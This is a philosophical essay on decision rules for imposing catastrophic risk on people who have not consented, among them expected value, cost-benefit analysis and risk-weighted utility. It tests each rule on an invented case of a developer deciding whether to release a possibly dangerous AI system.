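# Decision rules for imposing catastrophic risk on people who have not consented

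## What it means to impose a risk of catastrophe

A risk imposition is an act that raises other people's chance of suffering harm, whether or not harm follows. Driving through a town and switching on a toaster in a block of flats are both examples. The ethics of risk is the study of when such acts are permissible. Its hardest cases involve a possible catastrophe, meaning an outcome that kills a very large number of people, up to everyone. A government that tests a new kind of weapon may impose such a risk on the public, and so may a company that releases a powerful AI system. The people at risk have not agreed to it, and most of them never learn that anyone made a decision.

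Erman and Möller (2018), in *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory*, attribute philosophers' late interest in the ethics of risk to a division of labour. Moral theorists worked on cases with known outcomes, such as the trolley problem, and left uncertain outcomes to decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) show why this division fails. One person throws a brick from a high building at somebody below, and another throws a brick off the same building without checking whether anyone is there. The two acts clearly differ morally, but it is hard to see how a probability calculation could express the difference.

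The simplest rule, that nobody may put anyone else at risk, would forbid many everyday activities. Smith (2024) points out in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that making toast creates some chance, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills a neighbour. Driving a car in the neighbour's town creates a larger risk. A right against every such increase in risk, however tiny, "would make human society impossible", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

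An act that risks catastrophe can be wrong even if it turns out well. Suppose engineers must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50 percent chance of collapse. They don't reinforce it, and it holds. Almost nobody believes they decided correctly, despite the good result. Smith gives a starker case, in which a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never finds out, so the sleeper suffers neither injury nor fear. Even so, a bystander could rightly have used force to stop the man, and a court could rightly punish him.

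Judging a gamble by its results also fails when everyone's life is at stake, because anyone alive to judge it will have seen only a gamble that succeeded. A workable rule therefore has to permit making toast and forbid the gamble with the revolver, based on what the person deciding could know beforehand.

### Risk, uncertainty and third parties

"Risk" has several technical meanings. In much of risk analysis, it means the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity, usually counted in deaths, a usage that entered the field through a 1975 study of reactor safety. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* instead defines a risk as a pair consisting of a probability greater than zero and an undesirable outcome. The pair is the better definition here because it keeps information that the single number loses. A 1 in 1,000 chance of one death and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a thousand deaths give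 the same product, and one of the disputes is whether they should be treated the same way.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where the probability can be measured, from "uncertainty", where it cannot. Decision theorists still use this distinction, which Placani and Broadhead quote in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, but ordinary speakers and some philosophers do not. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) uses "risk" for any realistic possibility of harm, whether or not it has a numerical probability, arguing that people often lack a sufficient basis for a precise number. This wider sense is convenient for discussing public dangers, with "uncertainty" kept for cases where no well-founded probability exists.

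Those cases are common. Strictly speaking, only dice, coins and similar textbook devices have known probabilities, and treating any other probability as known is a simplification. The simplification is sometimes harmless, as with asteroid strikes, whose probability astronomers can calculate with good confidence. But experts who estimate the probability of human extinction through AI are guessing, and Stefánsson thinks they would readily say so.

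To impose a risk is to expose others to it, as someone does by rolling boulders off a cliff, rather than to take it oneself, as a rock climber does. Van de Poel (2025) draws this distinction in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*. In the standard picture of risk imposition, one party acts and the other is passive. Steigleder accepts an objection, which goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, that the victim also contributes, if only by being in a particular place at a particular time. He keeps the standard picture anyway because the victim often has every right to be there. That seems correct, and the objection loses nearly all its force for a worldwide catastrophe, where being anywhere on Earth is enough to make someone a potential victim.

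A third party is a person who bears a risk without having taken the decision or agreed to bear it. This definition does not depend on who benefits. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, distinguishes three roles in a risky decision: those at risk, those who benefit and those who decide. One person can hold several roles at once. For example, a driver holds all three, while a farmer under a flight path who never flies is only at risk. Hansson argues that some combinations of roles are ethically suspect in themselves.

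### What counts as a catastrophe

A train accident at Kaprun in Austria killed 155 people. The country held two days of national mourning, and the regional governor called the accident a catastrophe. In 2010, 552 people died on Austria's roads, but few would call those deaths a catastrophe. The yearly toll had been falling, which was cause for celebration. Stefánsson uses this contrast to test three definitions of catastrophe.

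The philosopher Martin Peterson defines catastrophe by a threshold. Given a measure u of how good or bad outcomes are for some person or society, and a chosen level n, an outcome o is catastrophic if u(o) ≤ n. The train accident can fall below the threshold while each road accident stays above it. But much depends on how we group outcomes. If a minister raises the speed limit and 155 more people die in scattered crashes over the next four months, those deaths may count as one outcome of one decision, and so as a catastrophe.

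Ralph Keeney's definition, which has become common in economics, ranks risks rather than outcomes. Let (p, k) be a probability p of k deaths. The risk (p, k) is more catastrophic than (p′, k′) if pk = p′k′ and k′ < k. That is, if two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the more catastrophic one is less likely but would kill more people. Suppose that exactly one person dies on the roads each day, and that each day there is also a 1 in 155 chance of a train accident that kills 155. Both risks have one expected death a day, but the train risk is more catastrophic. The definition's weakness is that it requires exact probabilities. Without them, it cannot classify the dangers of AI or geo-engineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), which most people would name first if asked for examples of catastrophic risks.

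According to the American judge Richard Posner, a catastrophe must cause harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with the events before it. The Kaprun funicular fire may well meet this requirement, but a year of road deaths does not.

Stefánsson declines to choose among the three definitions. The choice hardly matters for the largest disasters. The death of everyone would fall below any reasonable threshold, concentrate the deaths as much as possible and be unlike any earlier event. This section's opening definition, an outcome that kills a very large number of people, is a rough threshold of Peterson's kind. Keeney's idea remains useful for describing how the deaths from a risk are distributed.

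### How catastrophic risk differs from ordinary risk

In an ordinary public risk, whether one person is harmed is mostly independent of whether others are. In one case Smith discusses, a man tips a toxic chemical into a river with a million people living downstream, and each of them has an independent one-in-a-million chance of exposure to a harmful dose. The expected number of victims is one, and the chance of at least one victim is about 63 percent. If the chemical were instead in a sealed tank with a one-in-a-million chance of bursting and poisoning all million people, each person's risk and the expected number of victims would be the same. But there would almost certainly be no victims, and if there were any, there would be a million. In a catastrophe the victims die together, and neither the individual's risk nor the expected number of victims reflects this.

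Whether it should matter that deaths would happen together is less obvious than it looks. Stefánsson describes a remote village whose only two doctors are Ann and Bob. Under the first option, exactly one of them dies, and each is equally likely to be the one. Under the second, there is a 50% chance that both die and a 50% chance that neither does. Each option has one expected death, but the second might leave the village with no doctor, which is a good reason to avoid it. Deaths that happen together can destroy something that survivors would have kept going. But the second option also treats Ann and Bob more equally, since they share the same fate whatever happens.

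The public does not clearly share the planner's aversion to large accidents. Rheinberger and Treich's *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* reviewed studies of whether people prefer to spread losses more evenly when the average loss stays the same. It found more evidence against this preference than for it. Studies of attitudes cannot settle what people ought to prefer, but these findings weaken the claim that extra caution about catastrophes merely carries out the public's wishes.

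Catastrophic losses also cannot be repaired, which rules out compensation as a way of making a risky activity acceptable. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, uses the example of air travel, where falling debris will occasionally injure someone on the ground. In his example, ten million people live under the flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of injury, and $500,000 fully compensates for an injury. Promising to pay that sum is a compromise between grounding all aircraft and leaving the injured uncompensated. The usual standard for full compensation, from the philosopher Robert Nozick, is that the payment must leave the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. A single death already strains that standard because money can reach only the family, and extinction would leave no one to pay or be paid.

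Any payment for extinction would therefore have to come in advance. Endörfer also considers paying the people under the flight paths in advance. Each would get 50 cents, which is $500,000 multiplied by a one-in-a-million chance. He argues that it would be callous to tell a farmer who has just lost an arm that the 50 cents settled the matter.

Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, proposes a moral limit based on this feature. She wants a principle strict enough to rule out the large-scale risks that have ended in catastrophe but loose enough not to halt desirable progress. The first version of her proposal makes it wrong to impose a risk of harm that is irreparable in principle, by which she means the permanent loss of a whole kind of thing. The second makes it wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm on a scale that no one could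 realistically repair. The first version is restricted to kinds because every death is irreparable for the person who dies, so a limit on all irreparable harm would again ban driving. The end of humanity would be the loss of a kind, while one road death presumably would not. This may be the right place to draw the line, though a disaster that killed a billion people but spared the species would then have to fall under the second version.

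Finally, nobody can opt out of a risk to the whole planet. Patients can refuse an operation, and a person who fears falling debris can move house, though at some expense. Van de Poel lists voluntariness among the factors that affect which risks people will accept, and he regards it as a legitimate ethical concern, unlike familiarity, which may be a bias. The basic problem with consent is that respecting one person's refusal requires stopping the act for everybody, including those who would gladly take the chance.

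### The standard case

Every rule discussed below will be applied to the following invented case. A developer has built an AI system and can release it now or wait a year. Releasing it now carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Otherwise, it saves 200,000 people who would die if the developer waited, perhaps because new treatments reach them a year sooner. Waiting carries no chance of catastrophe. The developer knows all these figures, and nobody outside the company has agreed to either option.

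| Choice | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1 in 100,000 | All 8 billion people die |
| Release now | 99,999 in 100,000 | The 200,000 live |
| Wait a year | Certain | The 200,000 die |

The expected number of deaths from the catastrophe is 8 billion divided by 100,000, or 80,000, compared with 200,000 people saved. The 80,000 is an average over two possible outcomes, one in which the catastrophe kills everyone and one in which it does not happen. In Hansson's terms, the 200,000 are both at risk and among the beneficiaries, while nearly 8 billion others are at risk and receive none of the benefits counted in this case.

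The probability in the standard case is not an estimate of any real system's danger, and some people in the industry fear far worse odds. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Franzen also reports that Anthropic's alignment science lead put the chance of human extinction through AI within a decade above 10 percent. That is more than ten thousand times the figure in the standard case, although it covers a decade of AI development rather than a single release.

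A developer who chose to release might call the decision justifiable, and the word would be ambiguous. Somebody can give an honest and complete account of their reasons for a gamble and still have no answer to a person who stands to lose by it. Two terms keep the meanings apart:

- *Justifiability to each* is the test used in contractualism, the moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon: the decision must be defensible to every person it affects.
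- *Explicability by reasons*, which van de Poel calls "weak justifiability", is the test that the decision-maker can state the moral reasons behind the decision and why, on balance, they seem to support it.

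## Maximising expected value

The quickest way to decide the standard case is to compare the 80,000 expected deaths from releasing now with the 200,000 certain deaths from waiting, and choose the option with fewer. This is an application of maximising expected value, a rule under which a decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the products, and chooses the option with the highest total.

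### The formula and its inputs

In symbols, the expected value of an act A is

EV(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Here o is a possible outcome, P(o given A) is the probability of that outcome if someone does A, U(o) is its value, and Σ means "add up over all the outcomes".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it.

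So a ranking of outcomes isn't enough. Everyone may agree that human extinction would be worse than 200,000 deaths, but applying the formula requires deciding how much worse.

One way to measure such gaps is to offer people gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We look for the gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam that this person likes as much as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that gamble has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

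The value in the formula is usually goodness or utility rather than money. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli pointed out that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a 50 percent chance of 20,000, while a pauper could not, because an extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many. Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, distinguishes two versions of the rule. Bernoulli's version maximises expected goodness. The modern version, which Frank Ramsey introduced in the 1920s, maximises expected "utility", an artificial quantity that can differ from goodness and so allows for risk aversion. Broome thinks Bernoulli was right. The calculations below follow Bernoulli and treat every death as equally bad.

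The probabilities can also be interpreted in different ways, as the decision-maker's own degrees of belief, as objective chances, or as the degrees of belief that the evidence supports. The last interpretation seems best for decisions about other people's lives, because if the developer's own beliefs counted, a developer could make a release permissible just by being overconfident. The issue does not arise in the standard case, because the developer knows the probabilities.

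### Why maximising is thought rational

People often find the rule attractive once they understand it, but Broome thinks its only sound justification comes from defending its axioms one by one. The best-known axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published them in 1944. They concern a person's preferences among gambles:

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
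- *Transitivity*: a person who prefers C to B, and B to A, also prefers C to A.
- *Continuity*: if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. However terrible A is, a small enough chance of it is worth taking for the sake of C.
- *Independence*: if B is better than A, then a gamble that gives B with some probability and C otherwise is better than a gamble that gives A with that same probability and C otherwise.

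Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is some scale of value on which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. Anyone who rejects the rule outright must therefore reject at least one axiom.

The usual defence of Transitivity is the "money pump". A person who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and who starts with A, will trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. The person now has A again and less money, and the cycle can start over. Many defenders of risk aversion give up the Independence axiom.

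Continuity matters most for catastrophes. Someone who believes that no benefit could justify even a tiny chance of extinction is rejecting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that many people who think they would never accept a gamble between death and winning $10, at any odds, would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. Crossing a street carries a tiny chance of death. The example is persuasive about the risks people take with their own lives, but it doesn't show that they may take the same gamble with a stranger's life.

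The theorem also concerns only one person's preferences, and the scale it produces can't be compared with anyone else's. Two people can rank the three cities identically and accept the same gambles even if one loves Cardiff and the other merely tolerates it. The axioms therefore support multiplying by probabilities, but adding up lives across 8 billion people needs a separate moral premise, such as that each death counts equally.

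The economist John Harsanyi offered an argument for the missing step. He argued that people choosing the arrangements of a society without knowing who they would be in it, each assuming an equal chance of being anybody, would choose the arrangement with the highest expected value. In the standard case, someone with an equal chance of being any of the 8 billion would face a 1 in 40,000 chance of dying if the developer waits and a 1 in 100,000 chance if it releases, so they would choose release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk doubts that this thought experiment helps with actual risks, because people's real uncertainties are nothing like ignorance of their own place in society. If the 200,000 are patients with a known disease, nearly everyone else already knows that release would expose them to a risk without curing them of anything.

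### The long run, and gambles that end it

A more practical argument for the rule is based on repetition. By the laws of large numbers, if someone takes the same gamble many times, the average result per gamble will almost certainly be close to the expected value. Casinos and insurers with many similar, unconnected policies can rely on this.

The long-run argument for maximising expected value has familiar weaknesses. People make many important choices only once or twice, such as whom to marry. The argument also requires the gambles to be independent, and often they aren't. For instance, a failed course of antibiotics makes the next course more likely to fail. Even in an endless series, a result far from the average remains possible.

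Extinction makes the problem worse because the first loss ends the series, leaving no later releases to make up for it. Suppose developers faced the standard case repeatedly and released every time. Each release would have a positive expected value, but after about 69,000 releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. Before extinction, the average gain would be 200,000 lives per release, well above the expected value.

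Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives a version of this with much higher odds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release by every company carried an independent 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

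For catastrophes, the case for maximising expected value has to rest on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone, because nobody can reassure the public that the gamble will average out. This doesn't refute the rule, since the axioms don't depend on repetition and a careful maximiser can calculate the expected value of a whole policy of repeated releases.

### Cost-benefit analysis

Governments mostly apply the rule through cost-benefit analysis, which *Cost–Benefit Analysis* defines as a collection of techniques for weighing advantages against disadvantages numerically. The common unit is usually money, so an analyst assessing a safety regulation needs to put a price on reducing the risk of death.

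That price is the value of a statistical life. Researchers find out how much people will pay for a small reduction in their chance of dying by asking them or observing what they do. American agencies rely mainly on wages, comparing pay in dangerous jobs with pay in safer ones. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. This is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which gives annual values, up from $9.1 million for 2012. It is a price for many small risks and does not assume that anyone has agreed to die for that sum.

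Effects that an analyst doesn't price tend to drop out of the comparison. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule without putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air (Reilly 2026, *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*). The agency explained that its old method had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026). The law professor Caroline Cecot objects, in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*, that unpriced benefits predictably count for less than priced costs, and that the costs are uncertain too. Her objection applies equally to catastrophes, because an analyst who omits a possible disaster on the grounds that its probability is uncertain gets the same total as one who considers it impossible.

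Courts have a version of the rule as well. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted into a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank with her cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the injury L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for failing to take a precaution if

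B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He noted the short winter days and the busy wartime harbour, and held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

In the standard case, the precaution is to wait a year. The burden of waiting (B) is 200,000 lives, and the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the loss (P × L) is 80,000 lives. Since B is larger than P × L, a developer who released without waiting would not be negligent by Hand's formula.

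### What governments should pay to prevent catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that cost-benefit analysis, done by standard American methods, can give serious weight to unlikely disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they derive a risk of at least 17 percent over the next century from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war combined. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85 percent per decade. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

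They next consider a package of measures that includes vaccine research, better detection of new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in a few steps:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 5/9 × 0.1 percentage points | At least 0.055 points |
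| American lives saved on average | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted at 7% a year for ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |

The package passes comfortably, although most of the inputs are deliberately unfavourable to it. The $7 million was the bottom of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, and 7 percent was the highest discount rate in use. The benefits exceed the costs more than twentyfold with the department's main figure for that year, a 3 percent discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic. These results do not depend on future generations, and about 80 percent of the American years of life saved would go to people already alive.

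The weakest input is the size of the risk reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Nobody has a measurement to check this judgement against. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points, so their conclusion holds if they have overestimated the reduction modestly, but not if they have overestimated it tenfold.

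The same method puts a price on imposing a risk. In the standard case, a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to 3,300 expected deaths among 330 million Americans. At $14.2 million per death, the expected cost to the United States alone is about $47 billion. However, the $14.2 million figure comes largely from the extra pay workers accepted for dangerous jobs, and the people exposed by a release have not agreed to any such trade.

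### When a small chance dominates the sum

A maximiser often has to prepare for something that probably won't happen. Broome's example is a fire extinguisher, which is worth buying even though the house is unlikely to burn. He complains that climate scientists concentrate on the most likely amount of warming. More than half of the estimates he discusses gave a probability above 5 percent that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 6.7°C of warming. That much warming could cause the human population to collapse, and the economist Martin Weitzman has argued that this small chance of catastrophe should be our main concern.

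Broome argues that whether the small chance of catastrophe dominates the calculation depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. He rejects Weitzman's assumption that its badness has no limit, since humans are a finite species on a finite planet. He roughly estimates that the likely effects of climate change will kill tens of millions of people. A 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe that killed billions would also kill tens of millions on average, so the catastrophe doesn't greatly outweigh the likely harm.

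The standard case has the same structure. Taking the lives saved if all goes well and subtracting the expected deaths from the catastrophe gives

0.99999 × 200,000 − 0.00001 × 8,000,000,000 = 199,998 − 80,000 ≈ 120,000

The rule therefore favours release by about 120,000 lives. The possible loss is 40,000 times larger than the gain, but it is too improbable to change the result.

The verdict is less secure than that margin suggests. Release and waiting have equal expected value when the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 40,000, only two and a half times the stipulated figure. This does not matter if the probability is known, but a developer with a real system would need to estimate the chance of an unprecedented event to within a factor of two or three, and no one can currently do that for AI.

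### Counting future people

So far the sum has included only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ future people, or ten million billion, could live on Earth. Häggström uses this figure to show how much counting future people changes the sum. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8,000 lives if we count only the present population, and 10 billion if we count Bostrom's future people.

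In the standard case the probability is ten times higher, so the expected loss is

0.00001 × 10¹⁶ = 100 billion lives

The 200,000 lives saved by an early release are negligible by comparison, so the conclusion reverses. The release would be acceptable only if the probability of catastrophe were below about 1 in 50 billion.

Far fewer than 10¹⁶ people are enough to reverse the verdict. The expected loss exceeds 200,000 lives once extinction would mean losing more than 20 billion, which is the 8 billion now alive and another 12 billion to come. With Bostrom's figure, the verdict reverses even if each future life has only slightly more than a millionth of the weight of a present life. A maximiser will therefore favour release in the standard case only if they give future people almost no weight or expect very few of them.

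Broome describes a common view, which he calls the "intuition of neutrality", that it is good to make people's lives better but not good in itself to add extra people to the world. If so, it is hard to see why the absence of those extra people would be bad. Yet most people also find the thought of human extinction appalling, and Broome says that anyone who holds both views has to explain how they fit together. He leaves the question open and says that the problem of the value of population has proved particularly hard to solve.

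Shulman and Thornley raise a different difficulty, which is that counting future people would demand too much of governments. If the absence of those people would be an overwhelming loss, governments should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in extinction risk. They might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to fund it all. Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government cannot base its policy on such a premise because voters would not accept these measures. Their argument concerns what governments can and may do, and it leaves open whether the premise is true. A private developer also has no electorate, so it cannot cite voters' limited concern for the future.

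Häggström takes the 8,000 expected deaths seriously, but he won't declare a risk forbidden on that basis alone, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. He has also come to see appeals to future generations as an impractical detour in arguments about AI, because people now alive could be among the victims.

### Who bears the risk, who gains and who agreed

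The sum would come to about 120,000 lives in favour of release whether all 8 billion people had voted for it or against it. It would also stay the same if the 200,000 people saved all lived in the developer's own country. The formula includes outcomes, probabilities and values, but not the relations between the people involved.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk shows how maximising expected value can be unfair. In its example, someone must expose either one person to a 90 percent chance of death or a hundred people to a 1 percent chance each. The first option has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has 1, so a maximiser has to choose the first, though many people would prefer to share the risk.

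Cost-benefit analysis also ignores how gains and losses are distributed. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* explains that a policy passes if its total monetary gains exceed its losses, even if some people end up worse off. One remedy is to give extra weight to poorer people's gains and losses. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes the US government's 2023 guidance for regulators, which recommended such weights. President Trump then revoked that guidance and restored the 2003 version, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

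Philosophers who defend expected value make a more general version of this reply. The formula does not limit outcomes to numbers of deaths. We can describe an outcome as "200,000 people live, and 8 billion have been put at risk without their consent", and give it a lower value than the same outcome with consent. The description can also include lies, broken promises and unfair shares of danger. A ranking of expected values can therefore reproduce the ranking of acts in a theory of rights or duties.

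In the standard case, the verdict then depends heavily on the details. Suppose we add a fixed penalty for each person exposed without consent. With 8 billion people exposed, a penalty of 1/60,000 of a life per person adds up to about 133,000 lives, enough to make release wrong. But the same penalty would also apply to making toast, where it would be far out of proportion to the danger, so the penalty should presumably shrink with the risk. We could instead count each death that the developer causes as worse than a death it fails to prevent. To reverse the verdict, a death caused would have to count more than two and a half times as much, and the theory of expected value does not determine whether it should.

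The main problem with this reply is that if we may redescribe outcomes freely, we can make almost any choice maximise expected value, so the rule excludes almost nothing. We then need an independent account of rights and consent to decide which values to assign. Redescription also weakens the rule's foundations. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that any outcome could be a prize in a gamble at any odds, including certainty. An outcome that includes "having faced a 1 in 100,000 risk without consent" cannot be received for certain.

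Absolute prohibitions are even harder to include in an expected value calculation. If killing an innocent person is worse than any amount of other harm, then even a minute chance of killing one outweighs every ordinary benefit, and almost every act carries such a chance. The entry on risk goes further and holds that even the broadest descriptions of outcomes omit the wrong of risk-taking itself, because that wrong is not a property of any outcome. This seems too strong, since the fact that someone ran a risk can be part of an outcome's history. But anyone who counts that fact against the outcome must already have decided that running the risk was wrong, and how wrong. The alternative is to leave consent and fairness out of the calculation and treat them as separate limits on when anyone may act on its result.

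## Giving the worst case extra weight, or ignoring remote ones

Maximising expected value gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone 1/100,000 of the weight of certain extinction. By this measure, releasing saves about 120,000 more lives than waiting in expectation. Someone who finds this too permissive can keep the outcomes and their values but change how much the probabilities count. Risk-weighted utility and maximin both give the worst outcome more weight than expected value does. A negligible-risk threshold has the opposite effect, because it lets a decision-maker ignore a sufficiently improbable disaster.

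### Risk-weighted expected utility

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher called Sheila who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and the two are equally likely. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, yet choosing the first seems sensible. Bernoulli's explanation of caution about money doesn't apply here, because the hundredth species is worth as much to Sheila as the first.

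The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends a theory that permits Sheila's choice. People want to avoid things going very badly, and they also want a chance of things going very well. Buchak thinks no argument shows that one balance between these aims is correct, so two reasonable people can agree on every value and every probability and still choose differently. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, represents a person's balance by a function r. For a gamble with a worse outcome worth L and a better outcome worth H, where p is the probability of the better one,

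REU = L + r(p) × (H − L)

The calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by r(p) instead of its probability, p. If r(p) = p, this gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = pᵏ with k above 1, the better outcome gets less weight than its probability and the worse one gets more. With k = 2, the risky reserve scores 0.25 × 100 = 25 for Sheila, compared with 49 for the safe one. She would choose the safe one even with k = 1.03.

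When k is a whole number, the score is the result Sheila could expect if she played the gamble k times and kept only the worst outcome.

In the standard case, let waiting be worth 0. Then L is −8 billion lives, H is 200,000 and p is 0.99999, so

REU(release) = −8,000,000,000 + 0.99999ᵏ × 8,000,200,000 ≈ 200,000 − k × 80,000

| k | Weight on the catastrophe | Score for release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
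| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | +120,000 | Release |
| 2 | 2 in 100,000 | +40,000 | Release |
| 2.5 | 2.5 in 100,000 | About 0 | Tie |
| 3 | 3 in 100,000 | −40,000 | Wait |

Release and waiting tie at k = 2.5, which gives the worse half of the possibilities nearly five times the weight of the better half. Buchak suggests, while calling her numbers very speculative, that a reasonable person could care five times as much about the worse half, but hardly more than that. So a developer would have to be about as cautious as Buchak thinks a reasonable person could be before release stopped looking better than waiting.

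Risk weighting with powers of p is therefore a milder correction than it first appears. It multiplies a small probability of disaster by two or three, while estimates of AI risk differ by far more. Buchak's limit on the two halves also allows other curves, including one that stays low until p reaches 0.9999 and then climbs steeply to 1. Such a curve could respect the five-to-one limit and still give the worst 1 in 100,000 of outcomes more than 6 percent of the total weight, which would rule out release by a margin of hundreds of millions of lives. People's attitudes to coin tosses don't show which curve they ought to use for extinction.

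### Choosing for people whose attitude to risk is unknown

Unlike Sheila, who risks her own holiday, the developer risks the lives of other people, who have no reason to accept the developer's k.

Buchak's answer is the Risk Principle, from her earlier article *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). Someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude within reason. In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver would need every passenger's permission to pick them up in that car, but would not need permission to mend the belts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the chance. She contrasts this with buying ice cream for a friend whose tastes you don't know, where slight evidence is enough to justify chocolate or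 vanilla because neither flavour is the default.

She applies the principle to climate policy, where future people bear most of the danger and nobody can ask them about it. In her example, unrestricted industry gives them a 5 percent chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and otherwise a benefit of 500. Cutting emissions lowers the chance of disaster to 1 percent but removes the benefit. Industry has the higher expected value, −25 against −100. With k = 2.5, however, industry scores about −764 and cutting emissions about −248, so cutting emissions ranks higher.

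The strictest extension of Buchak's principle to groups would forbid any departure from maximum caution unless everyone affected wanted it. Buchak sees some merit in this extension but does not endorse it, because it gives no weight to the wishes of people who would happily take the risk. The developer in the standard case knows the attitudes of almost none of the 8 billion people exposed. If it assumes they are all as cautious as Buchak thinks is reasonable, the options come out roughly tied, and the decision depends on a guess about where reasonable caution ends.

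Pettigrew tests the same idea with a mountaineering example. The leader of a roped party of eight has reached a dangerous stretch. If she falls, everybody falls with her. She can't consult the others, but she has climbed with them for years and knows they all value the summit and fear injury exactly as much as she does. They differ only in their attitude to risk, which would lead five to go on and three to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

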